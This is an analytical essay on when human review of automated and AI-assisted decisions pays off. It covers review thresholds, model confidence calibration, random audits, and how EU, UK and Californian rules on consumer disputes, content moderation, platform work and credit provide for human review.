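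The reviewer's error rate includes correct outcomes that she changes to wrong ones. In the previous section's example, she cut the error rate from 10% to 7.6%, which gives a threshold of €500. After an upgrade reduced the software's error rate to 5%, her review raised it to 5.8%, so no sum is large enough to justify her review. Whenever p is at or below q, review does not improve accuracy, although the parties may still want a hearing. A dispute over €20,000 would then need a better reviewer, or two people who read the file separately.

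The organisation also has to count the harm to whoever loses out because of the mistake. A shop that wrongly refuses Ines's €25 refund keeps the €25, so if it counted only its own losses, it would check the refunds it was about to pay but not the ones it was about to refuse.

A single threshold for all disputes can be misleading, because c and q depend on the type of case. If a reviewer's time costs €36 an hour, €12 buys 20 minutes, but Ines's reviewer only has to compare two dates. If that takes two minutes, costs €1.20 and leaves 1% of outcomes wrong, the threshold falls to about €17, and reviewing her €25 claim is worthwhile.

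Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar idea on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. They compared two ways of choosing 144 answers for review. One ranked answers by the risk of error alone, while the other also used the error's seriousness and how easily someone could correct it. Both found about the same number of wrong answers, but the second found about 102 that the available evidence could correct, against 43 for the first. The researchers assigned the scores for seriousness and ease of correction themselves, and no people did the reviews. In one run, the second method selected none of the answers that stretched a source beyond its scope. An ADR entity that ranked cases this way might never send disputes like Tomas's, where the evidence is hard to judge, to a person.

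### Small errors that repeat

A money threshold catches large individual losses but misses small ones, even if thousands of people suffer them. If a faulty rule refused 10,000 refunds of €25 each, a €240 threshold would send none of them to review. The formula assumes that a review corrects only one case. But if one review exposes the faulty rule and the shop fixes it, the €12 review also protects every later buyer.

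Bundling can help ADR entities with this problem. A bundle of 400 claims of €25 is in effect one decision about €10,000, which easily justifies reading several files carefully. According to the preamble of the 2025 EU directive, the people in charge of bundled cases need the same knowledge and skills as for single disputes. EU countries may also specify how similar the cases must be.

Some payment and marketplace companies let sellers set money thresholds, but these mostly determine when to stop contesting a claim. Klarna's *Disputes App in Merchant Portal* describes a minimum amount below which a dispute may end automatically. Whop, an online marketplace, lets sellers set the amount below which it refunds claims automatically. It also sends a case to its own team if the seller has not responded for seven days. Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for sellers, has a similar limit on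 automatic refunds. Chen's *Setting a Limit for Automated Alerts Refunds* uses $500 as an example.

None of these pages gives a standard sum or a calculation behind one. ADR entities also don't seem to publish a sum above which a person must review the outcome. The sellers' thresholds make sense for a seller who would spend more on contesting a €10 claim than on paying it, but they don't help a buyer whose claim the software refuses. Buyers who learn the limit can also keep false claims just below it.

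### Chow's rule

The sum at stake doesn't show how likely the software is to be wrong in a particular case. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. Under this rule, the program declines when the chance of an error is greater than the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case where declining to decide is treated as a fifth as bad as an error. With that ratio, a program handling refunds would grant a claim that is more than 80% likely to be valid, refuse one that is less than 20% likely to be, and send the rest to a person. It would grant a claim at either 88% or 96%, so it doesn't need exact probabilities as long as it puts each case on the correct side of both thresholds.

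The basic rule assumes that sending a case to a person always costs the same amount. If the reviewer can also make mistakes, review is worth its cost when p, the chance that the automated decision in that case is wrong, is greater than q + c/h. This is the earlier formula, with p estimated for one case instead of averaged over all of them. The table keeps the invented figures of 3% and €12.

| Harm from a wrong outcome | Review pays if the chance of error is above | Confidence needed to skip review |
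|---|---|---|
| €25 | 51% | 49% |
| €240 | 8% | 92% |
| €900 | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| €2,000 | 3.6% | 96.4% |

Requiring the program to be more confident before it decides a case reduces errors but sends more cases to a person. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show this trade-off, a curve that plots the error rate against the share of cases the program declines. An ADR entity could draw this curve from its own past cases before choosing a confidence threshold.

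### Learning to defer

The table assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every case, but disputes that confuse software may confuse people too. If the software and the reviewer each have a 60% chance of being right about Tomas's screen, sending her the file gains nothing. Methods for learning to defer therefore estimate whether a person would do better on a particular case. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats declining to answer as the special case of deferral in which there is one expert and the penalty for deferring is constant. With several experts, software could send Tomas's file to a technician and a dispute about contract terms to a lawyer. But it would have to learn from many cases in which someone had established the right answer, and a small ADR entity may not have enough of them.

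Reviewers also have limited time. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, developed a method that considers how sending a case to an expert can delay others in the queue. In their tests on medical exam questions, accounting for these delays made no difference when experts answered immediately but mattered a great deal when they were slow. They assumed that the experts were always right. In consumer disputes, such a method could send Tomas's case to a person when the queue is short and leave an identical one to the software when it is long. That may be efficient, but it would be hard to justify to the second consumer.

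### How reliable a model's stated confidence is

Chow's rule can fail if the probabilities are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that, in that case, separate thresholds for different kinds of answer work better than a single threshold. For example, a shop could require more confidence to refuse a refund than to grant one.

The easiest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for its confidence in its answer. A well-calibrated model is right in 90% of the cases where it gives 90% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. If low-confidence cases go to human reviewers, this pattern sends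 them too many easy cases and too few hard ones.

Some newer models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the average squared gap between stated probability and result, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105), but five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model of the kind an ADR entity might choose to save money. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so an organisation has to test accuracy and calibration separately.

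A platform also has to test its confidence threshold on each type of case. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found that four models were underconfident when recommending films and overconfident when recommending toys. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) estimated models' confidence from how often the models passed a decision to a person. By this measure, GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 points on content moderation. A 92% threshold that works for disputes about late parcels may therefore fail for disputes about broken laptops.

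DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that models differ greatly in how readily they hand a case to a person. Some made most decisions themselves even when they were right little more than half the time, while others handed over most decisions unless they were right more than 90% of the time. An organisation that only tells a model to ask for help when unsure therefore lets the model set the threshold. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking a person, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%.

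One alternative to stated confidence is to ask a second model. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) had models identify what a US court had cited a case for, and in 31% of the questions none of the listed answers was right. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong answer in 18.4% of all questions. Accepting its answer only when a second model agreed cut this to 9.4%, but raised the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily from 3% to 12.7%. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since in one example all six of the general language models he tested chose the same wrong one.

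Another option is a separate program that estimates whether the first model is right. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports that such a program was much better at finding errors than the model's own stated confidence. The model stated 100% confidence in some answers that the program gave less than a 1% chance of being right, and all of those answers were wrong. But in a company help desk example, people still had to check 79% of the answers to bring overall accuracy to 95%.

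Past reviews may be an ADR entity's most practical source for estimating the chance that a decision is wrong. A medical study, *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), used the rate at which clinicians had overturned comparable software answers to estimate confidence in each new one. If an entity's reviewers had reversed 12 of 60 refusals over late delivery, it could estimate the chance of error in the next one at about 20%, regardless of the model's own confidence score.

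Choosing cases by confidence can also be unfair. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) proposes that a cheap program decide the clear legal cases, a language model the uncertain ones, and a person those that remain uncertain. It warns that this selection can shift errors between groups of applicants and recommends monitoring for such shifts. For example, software might reject complaints written in clumsy Dutch with high confidence, so the people who most needed a human reviewer would not get one.

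### Unusual cases and vulnerable consumers

A case can be uncertain because the evidence is unclear or because the software's training data included nothing like it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls these ambiguity and novelty. More training data often won't resolve ambiguity, since data about other laptops won't show who broke Tomas's screen. A separate filter can detect novelty before the main program gives an answer. The filter would catch the first complaints about a new kind of product or a new type of fraud, but it would miss Ines's claim, because late parcels are common and the shop's program has always handled them wrongly.

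A consumer's vulnerability affects how much harm a mistake would do more than how likely a mistake is. The European Union wants vulnerable consumers to be able to use ADR entities' online tools, but under the directive their cases do not automatically go to a person. An entity could add an optional question to its form asking whether the consumer needs help or whether a delay would cause them hardship, but some people would not answer and others would exaggerate. Software that guessed vulnerability from someone's writing would be profiling them, and in a binding procedure this could make an otherwise exempt AI system high-risk.

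Anger is easier to detect, but waiting until a customer is angry may mean that a person steps in too late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 680,676 customer service chats on Taobao in August 2024. When an AI agent passed a chat to an employee because it couldn't solve the problem, customers were about as satisfied as in similar chats that employees had handled throughout. When it passed a chat on because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue was 6 percentage points higher. When employees stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier in the chat, ratings were 0.52 points lower.

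The experiment randomly assigned employees to work with or without the AI agent, but it did not randomly assign chats to different triggers, so harder problems may explain part of the difference. Employees also wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions after taking over angry chats from the AI agent. An organisation that waits for signs of anger will therefore start some reviews at a bad time and miss people who give up quietly.

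### Waiting for a party to ask

Review on request takes little staff time because most people don't ask for it. Suppose again that 800 of 10,000 outcomes are wrong. If 10% of the people affected by these errors ask for a review, the reviewer sees 80 of the errors. If she corrects 60% of those, she corrects 48, and 752 remain.

A perfect reviewer would correct all 80 and still leave 720 errors. If half of the people affected asked for a review, the original reviewer would correct 240 and leave 560. A clear notice and a simple form could therefore lead to more corrections than better training for reviewers, at least while so few people ask.

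Reviewing cases on request costs less per corrected error than reviewing every case. If 320 people with correct outcomes also ask for review, the organisation pays €4,800 for 400 reviews, or €100 for each of the 48 corrections. Reviewing everything costs €240 per error avoided. The parties have information that the software lacks, such as that the parcel came after the birthday, so their requests help identify wrong outcomes. But this method misses people who do not know that the outcome is wrong or that they can object.

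### Random audits

A random audit gives every outcome the same chance of review, whatever the sum at stake, the software's confidence or the consumer's situation. This matters because, as Saketos and colleagues explain, if people check only the cases the software sends them, nobody learns whether it was right about the rest. An early run of good results can make the software look more reliable than it is, so it sends fewer cases and nobody corrects the impression.

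Suppose an organisation draws 400 of the 10,000 outcomes at random and finds 32 wrong. The estimated error rate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level:

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.027

The true number of wrong outcomes is therefore probably between about 530 and 1,070. The €240 threshold is uncertain too. With the other figures unchanged, it would be about €520 at the low estimate and about €155 at the high one. The organisation would have to check about 1,600 cases to halve the margin of error.

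The audit costs €4,800, as much as the 400 reviews on request. It corrects at most 32 mistakes directly, but it also gives an error rate for cases that nobody disputed. That rate is much less precise for small groups. If only 40 of the 400 cases concern laptops and four of those are wrong, the true error rate for laptops could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. An audit can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects ten of the 10,000 outcomes, there is about a two in three chance that the sample includes none of them.

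The auditors' own mistakes can also distort the estimate. If they wrongly reject 3% of correct outcomes, they will report about 12 errors in 400 even if the software made no errors. A second person should therefore check at least the outcomes that the first auditor calls wrong.

German tax law already requires audits of this kind. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state audit office Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, explains that tax authorities using automated risk systems must have officials fully examine a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases, including points the software has not flagged. An auditor following the same rule at Ines's shop would compare the delivery dates even though the program had not flagged them.

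### What the law leaves to the organisation

An ADR entity cannot use the cost formula to refuse a review that the 2025 directive guarantees. Tomas is entitled to a review even if his claim is below €240, the model's confidence is 99%, or the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff. A random audit doesn't replace that right, because the sample may not include his case.

Under the GDPR, neither a low error rate nor a high review cost is an exception in its own right, so Klara keeps her right to human intervention however accurate the fraud software is. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, even those that are more accurate than the people overseeing them.

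For all other cases, these laws let the organisation choose what triggers human review. An ADR entity can send every large claim to a human reviewer, give priority to people in hardship or audit outcomes at random. A shop can do the same for refunds that fall outside Article 22. These laws don't require either to publish its thresholds.

The required reviews may use up the money for the voluntary ones. If traders lose half of 10,000 software-assisted disputes and request a review of each loss, those reviews cost €60,000 at €12 each. An ADR entity with a small budget might then drop its €4,800 random audit, even though the audit could uncover mistakes that harmed consumers who never complained. A country could prevent this by requiring random audits when it implements the directive.

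## Human review of AI decisions in other services

The EU has separate rules for software that removes a post, suspends a driver or refuses a loan, so organisations have less freedom to set their own threshold for human review in these cases. A driver is entitled to a human decision before losing access to the app, while a social media user gets human involvement only after complaining. The low threshold of the 2025 ADR directive might not work if it were extended to these services.

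### Content moderation

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), software may remove a post or suspend an account without anyone checking first, and a person has to be involved only once a user complains. The DSA gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and gives the same right to people who reported a post that the platform left up. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for these decisions, but platforms must send them, with reasons, without undue delay. Most small companies are exempt.

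It is unclear whether someone has to read every complaint. Hučková, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Resolving Disputes*, calls this a crucial question, because software alone makes the vast majority of decisions that users can complain about. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 complaints a month. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 16,700 hours, the work of roughly 100 full-time employees. If supervision only requires qualified staff to monitor the error rate and read a sample of 1,000 complaints, one full-time employee would be enough.

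The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue for something closer to the second reading, in which knowledgeable staff oversee and improve the whole system. The wording gives some support to both readings. "Supervision" is a looser word than "review", but the ban on purely automated means applies to the decisions themselves, and it is hard to see how a decision on a complaint that nobody opened could comply with it. The user can insist on human intervention anyway if the decision also falls under Article 22 GDPR, as the loss of an account someone earns a living from probably does. The second reading would therefore matter most for minor decisions, such as hiding a single comment.

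Users can also take the dispute to a certified settlement body under Article 21, such as Appeals Centre Europe, without complaining to the platform first. The body must normally decide within 90 days, or 180 if the dispute is highly complex, but it cannot impose a binding outcome. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If they win, the platform pays the body's fees and the users' reasonable expenses. If they lose, they owe the platform nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

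Article 21 requires settlement bodies to be independent and expert, but it doesn't give users a right to human review when a body's own software drafts the decision. The 2025 ADR directive lets consumers ask a person at the ADR entity to review a software-assisted outcome, but its preamble leaves moderation disputes to Article 21, on the ground that Article 21's rules on them are more detailed. A user who has lost an account with ten years of photographs therefore has no right to the review that a buyer can request in a €25 dispute with a shop.

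The DSA requires platforms to publish data that help show whether review works. They must report how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and how long decisions typically took, along with indicators of their software's accuracy and possible error rate. They must also report what share of the settlement bodies' decisions they carried out. The 2025 ADR directive requires nothing comparable from ADR entities that use software.

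### Platform work

Under Article 10(5) of the EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app, or any decision that does equivalent harm. The worker does not have to request this. The article has no exception for emergencies, so, read literally, it would bar software from freezing even a hijacked account, and platforms would need staff available at all hours to do so.

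Article 11 adds a right to review on request, which covers decisions that software made or supported. Workers can ask for an explanation and talk to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the decision. If the decision closes their account, withholds pay or affects other essential terms of their work, the platform must give them written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers or their representatives can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply.

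Although the article's title is "Human review", the paragraph on requests requires the platform to review the decision without specifying that a person must do it. A company might argue that software can do the review when less is at stake. The title and the contact person's role suggest that a person must do it, but national laws could easily make this clear by adding the words "by a human being".

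The deadlines are also poorly coordinated. If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, but the platform has two weeks from the worker's request for a review to reply. If a courier asks for a review on day 10, the platform can reply as late as day 24, ten days after the correction was due.

The directive gives the people who oversee the software more protection than the ADR directive does. They must have the power to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. The platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. An ADR entity cannot remove its reviewer without just cause, but the ADR directive does not expressly rule out milder penalties, such as a reprimand for changing too many drafts.

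Article 11 excludes business users, meaning people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in a commercial or professional capacity. Some self-employed workers may therefore lose the right to reasons and review. Article 10 still applies to them, so a person must decide whether to close their accounts.

Most platform workers cannot use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that in late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, adds Lithuania to the countries that met the deadline. It also reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and that about ten other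 countries had completed consultations or published plans.

The Commission urged governments to finish putting the directive into national law, The Brussels Times reports in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. It can take governments that don't to court, where they can be fined. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to weaken the directive, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, in cleaning, care and translation as well as driving and food delivery.

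Workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a driver in Germany still has to rely on the GDPR. A fine imposed on Uber in August 2026 suggests that this can work, but slowly. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 because, between 2018 and 2022, its software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings without meaningful human involvement. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. The authority also treated temporary deactivations as prohibited decisions, so a company cannot assume that a short suspension falls outside Article 22.

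Uber is appealing the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (CNA, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Even if the fine stands, the drivers won't receive the money. Some of them lost their income eight years before the decision, and a Swiss digital rights group is only now preparing a class action for compensation.

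### Consumer credit

The rule closest to the ADR directive's is in Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages, including many "buy now, pay later" offers. Consumers have a right to human review whenever a lender's check of whether they can repay involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is only part of how the decision is made. They don't have to show that a refusal did serious harm.

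The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give their own point of view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay and, if it used automated processing, mention the right to a human assessment. The article does not set a deadline for the review.

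Suppose Tomas applies to pay in instalments for a laptop to replace his broken one. Software recommends refusing him, and an employee confirms the refusal. To get a human review under the GDPR, he might have to show that the employee contributed nothing to the decision, but the credit directive lets him ask for a review without showing this. He might then explain that the software counted a loan he has already repaid.

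The reviewer has less freedom than a case handler in a dispute, because the lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. If Tomas cannot afford the instalments, the reviewer has to refuse him, even if they sympathise with him.

The directive also does not cover some decisions that feel much the same to consumers. It would probably not help CK, the Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a phone operator, because an agreement to pay for a continuing service as the company provides it is not credit under the directive. She would still have to rely on the GDPR.

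### A company's own customer service

Neither the ADR directive nor the sector rules above cover a shop that lets software refuse refunds. Some laws let customers reach a person, but that person may not be able to decide whether to give a refund. For example, Ines could get through to an employee who sees the word "delivered" on a screen and has no authority to pay the €25.

Article 12 of the DSA requires online intermediaries, including small marketplaces, to let their users choose a means of communication that does not rely solely on automated tools. Klara can use this to reach a person at the marketplace, but the article does not oblige that person to look into her account. Ines cannot use it, because a shop that only sells its own goods is not an intermediary.

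Spain goes further with its customer service law of December 2025, which gives companies a year to adapt. The law applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. Customers can ask to speak to a person, and companies must normally resolve complaints within 15 working days. But the law is mainly about service quality, and it does not require a person to make a new decision on every refund that software has refused.

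A similar EU-wide rule covers financial services sold at a distance. Since June 2026, under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, consumers dealing with a seller's chatbot or other online tool have had the right to speak to a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The European Commission has raised the idea of a broader right to human contact while preparing the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on manipulative design and other online practices. The value of such a right would depend on whether the person who answers can change the outcome.

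The GDPR therefore remains the main source of a right to human review in customer service. It protects Klara, but probably not Ines.

### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A company no longer needs a contract, consent or a specific law before it lets software make a significant decision, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health information. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

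For most decisions, the UK has in effect moved from requiring human approval, with exceptions, to offering human review on request. The quality of that review therefore matters more there, as does the ICO guidance's distinction between human involvement in a decision and human intervention afterwards. The law defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so they could strengthen or weaken the safeguard without a new Act of Parliament.

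California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that businesses using automated decision-making technology must follow from January 2027. The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work and healthcare. Earlier drafts also listed insurance and essential goods, but the regulator removed them after objections that the rules were too broad.

California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European test of meaningful involvement, but California has written it into the rules themselves.

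People can generally opt out of the technology for a listed decision, which the ADR directive does not allow. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. The list makes the rules easy to apply, because a shop can see that a €25 refund is not on it. But someone with a serious loss gets neither an opt-out nor an appeal if the decision is not listed.

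### The rules compared

The last column applies each rule to Klara's closed account. For the British and Californian rules, it assumes that she lives there.

| Rule | Trigger | Form of review | Who may ask | Time limit | Klara's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 ADR directive | Software influences an ADR entity's decision | Review on request | Either party | None for the review | Only if an ADR entity handles her case |
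| DSA, Article 20 | Complaint about a moderation decision | Qualified staff supervise the new decision | The user, or whoever reported the content | Six months to complain; reply without undue delay | Only if the closure was about her listings |
| DSA, Article 21 | Dispute about such a decision | Independent body, non-binding outcome | The same people | 90 days, or up to 180 | Same condition |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Restricting, suspending or closing a worker's account | Human approval | No request needed | Before the decision | No |
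| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Software takes or supports a decision about a worker | Review on request | The worker or a representative | Reply within two weeks | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Automated processing in a credit check | Explanation and review on request | The consumer | None for the review | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Human decision or, under an exception, review on request | The person affected | Normally one month | Yes |
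| Spain's customer service law | Contact with a company it covers | Conversation with a person | The customer | 15 working days for complaints | Contact, but no right to a new decision |
| UK rules | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Review on request | The person affected | Normally one month | Yes |
| California's rules | Listed decision without human involvement | Opt-out or human appeal | The consumer | 15 business days to stop after an opt-out | Doubtful |

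Klara's position under the DSA depends on why the marketplace closed her account. Article 20 covers closures on the ground that information provided by the user is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. If the fraud software flagged her listings as scams, the article applies, and the marketplace broke it by letting a second program reject her appeal. If the software flagged a login from a new phone, the marketplace can argue that the closure was not based on information she provided. The message about "suspicious activity" fits both explanations, so the marketplace could choose whichever suits it once she complains.

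Article 20 also requires platforms to reverse a decision if the complaint shows that the user's conduct did not justify it. This could support a broader reading, but the requirement applies to complaints that already fall under the article. Klara would be safer relying on both the DSA and the GDPR, since the GDPR applies whatever the reason for the closure.

The Platform Work Directive would give Klara the strongest protection, but it excludes services through which private individuals resell goods, such as the one where she earned €2,000 selling children's clothes. If the same fraud software flagged a courier in Italy, a person would have to decide whether to suspend the account. The directive doesn't give Klara this protection, even though she needs the money for rent just as a courier might.

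In California, she could argue that closing an account with money in it denies her a financial service, since the rules count transmitting funds as one. The marketplace would reply that it provides a place to sell things and only holds the proceeds. The outcome would depend on how its payment service works, which has little to do with how much she needs human review.

### What the low threshold relies on

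A party to an ADR procedure can get a review without giving a reason or showing a minimum loss. This can work because the consumer and the trader want opposite results, the ADR entity is meant to be neutral, and both sides' documents are in one file. Other services lack at least one of these features.

When two parties want opposite results, almost every mistake hurts someone who has a reason to object. This is only partly true of credit decisions. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 30 people who could have repaid and wrongly accepts 30 who cannot. Those it refused may ask for a review, but those it accepted are pleased to have the money and may not notice the mistake until they miss a payment months later. Even if everyone who was refused asked for a review and the reviewer made no mistakes, half of the errors would remain. Someone therefore also has to check a random sample of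 approved loans.

Content moderation often has two opposed sides, since the EU's Digital Services Act lets both the author of a post and the person who reported it complain. But other readers don't know what the software removed, and harmful posts can stay up because nobody reports them. Published error rates and random checks can partly make up for this. In platform work such as ride-hailing, the driver and the company are opposed, but the passenger who gave the low rating usually takes no part in the review. The driver then can't question the rating, so the reviewer needs the passenger's reasons or should give the rating less weight.

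Requesting a review is worth the effort when the reviewer is neutral. In credit, platform work and customer service, the request goes back to the company that made the decision. Lowering the threshold for review lets more people request one, but doesn't give the company any more reason to admit a mistake. The law can compensate by requiring a person to make the decision in the first place, protecting reviewers from their employer, or adding an appeal to someone outside the company. The Platform Work Directive does all three for account closures, with access to impartial dispute resolution as the outside appeal.

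Human approval costs more than review on request, so it makes most sense where waiting causes large losses. A refused borrower can often apply to another lender the same day, but a suspended driver who normally earns €100 a day, five days a week, would lose €1,000 if the platform took the full two weeks it has to reply. If the suspension was a mistake, lifting it after two weeks would not return the lost income unless the driver also got compensation.

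Services also differ in what the case file contains, which is easy to overlook. An ADR entity has the claim, the reply and the evidence, and a second person can read all of it. A lender has an application form and often a score from another company, and the SCHUFA ruling made clear that neither company may be able to explain the whole decision alone. A driver's record may contain thousands of trips, location points and ratings, and both the reviewer and the driver need to know which of them the software relied on.

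The Platform Work Directive requires written reasons and lets courts order a platform to disclose evidence. In content moderation, the evidence is often just the post, but in Appeals Centre Europe's experience, platforms do not always hand it over. A right to review therefore needs a duty to keep the evidence and give it to the reviewer. Otherwise, an organisation can prevent review by not recording how it reached its decisions.

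### AI agents that act at once

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, such as reading a complaint, checking the order and paying a refund, without waiting for instructions at each step. It can lack all of these features at once, because the company owns it, the other party may not know it has acted, and there is no file unless someone has told it to keep a log.

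The ADR directive's threshold also becomes less useful when an AI agent handles complaints. It covers any step that influences the outcome, which is a manageable number of steps when software sorts complaints and drafts proposals. But an agent may take 200 small steps to settle one complaint, and most of them influence the result, so the threshold does not help the company decide which of them a person should review.

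Review on request is even less effective when an AI agent makes decisions quickly. In a hypothetical case, an agent misreads a change in the refund policy and wrongly pays a €25 refund every second. In an hour, it would make 3,600 payments totalling €90,000. A person spending ten minutes on each would need 600 hours to review them, and some buyers would already have spent the money. If the agent wrongly refused the refunds instead, the shop would keep the €90,000 and might hear from only a few hundred of the buyers.

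A better threshold for agents is whether someone can undo the action. The agent could freeze a withdrawal, for example, but not permanently close an account or send its balance elsewhere. The company can also limit the damage an agent does before anyone checks its work. If the agent may pay at most 100 refunds an hour before an employee checks a sample, the same fault costs €2,500 in the first hour.

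A freeze on Klara's €2,000 can be reversed, but her landlord may not wait for the rent. A temporary freeze should therefore expire unless a person renews it within a day or two, so that the company doesn't benefit from doing nothing. The Platform Work Directive is stricter, because it requires a human decision even for a suspension. That protects a driver's daily income, but it would also prevent an AI agent from suspending an account that a thief has taken over.

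The agent must also leave a record that a person can use. A complete log of 200 steps is hard to read, so the reviewer needs a short account of what the agent did, with links to the documents and messages it relied on. The company must also be able to find everyone else affected by the same fault, because a single complaint may be the first sign of 3,600 errors.

Consumers may use agents too. If Ines's shopping agent accepts a €5 voucher from the shop's agent as full settlement for the late parcel, the two sides are again opposed, but no person on either side knows about the deal. Human review of the shop's agent would not help much, since it did nothing wrong. Ines would need a way to limit what her own agent can give up, and perhaps a short period to cancel the settlement.

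### One general rule or separate rules

In *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues argue that Article 22 GDPR can develop into a right for everyone, alongside the special rules for platform work. Workers' rights have usually depended on being an employee, and platforms and their drivers disagree about whether drivers are employees. Article 22 protects drivers as people whose data the company uses, whether or not they are employees.

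Clifford and colleagues link the right to human intervention with works councils, which gave European workers a say in how factories used new machines. They argue that people affected by automated decisions should likewise be able to respond to those decisions and influence them. They also point out that a platform cannot use its terms of service to make drivers waive the right.

The main practical advantage of a general rule is that it leaves fewer gaps. Klara falls outside the rules on platform work and credit, and perhaps outside the DSA, but the GDPR still protects her. A general rule also covers services that did not exist when legislators wrote it. People are also more likely to know about one right than about six, each with its own deadline and conditions.

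EU legislators have mostly added separate rules for individual services, and Human Rights Watch wants governments to implement the rules for platform workers without delay. Rules for a single service can name the decisions that do the most harm, which avoids arguments about what "similarly significant" means. They can also require human approval for those decisions, set a two-week deadline, and make up for protections the service lacks, for example by protecting a company's reviewers when there is no neutral body.

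The Uber fine supports both sides. The general rule protected drivers in France before any platform work law applied to them, and the penalty was large enough to matter to a large company. But the authority took years to establish that the software had made prohibited decisions, and the company still disputes it. Under the Platform Work Directive, a driver would only have to show that no person had decided on the suspension, and would not have to prove that its effect was serious.

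Extending the ADR directive's threshold to all automated decisions would be a poor compromise. The directive doesn't need a test of seriousness because consumers who reach an ADR entity have normally complained to the trader, failed to get a satisfactory answer and filled in a form, which removes many trivial cases. Without those steps, a right to review whenever software influences a decision would cover spam filters, search rankings and the order in which a shop answers its emails. If people objected to one in a thousand such decisions, a platform that handles a billion a day would receive a million requests daily.

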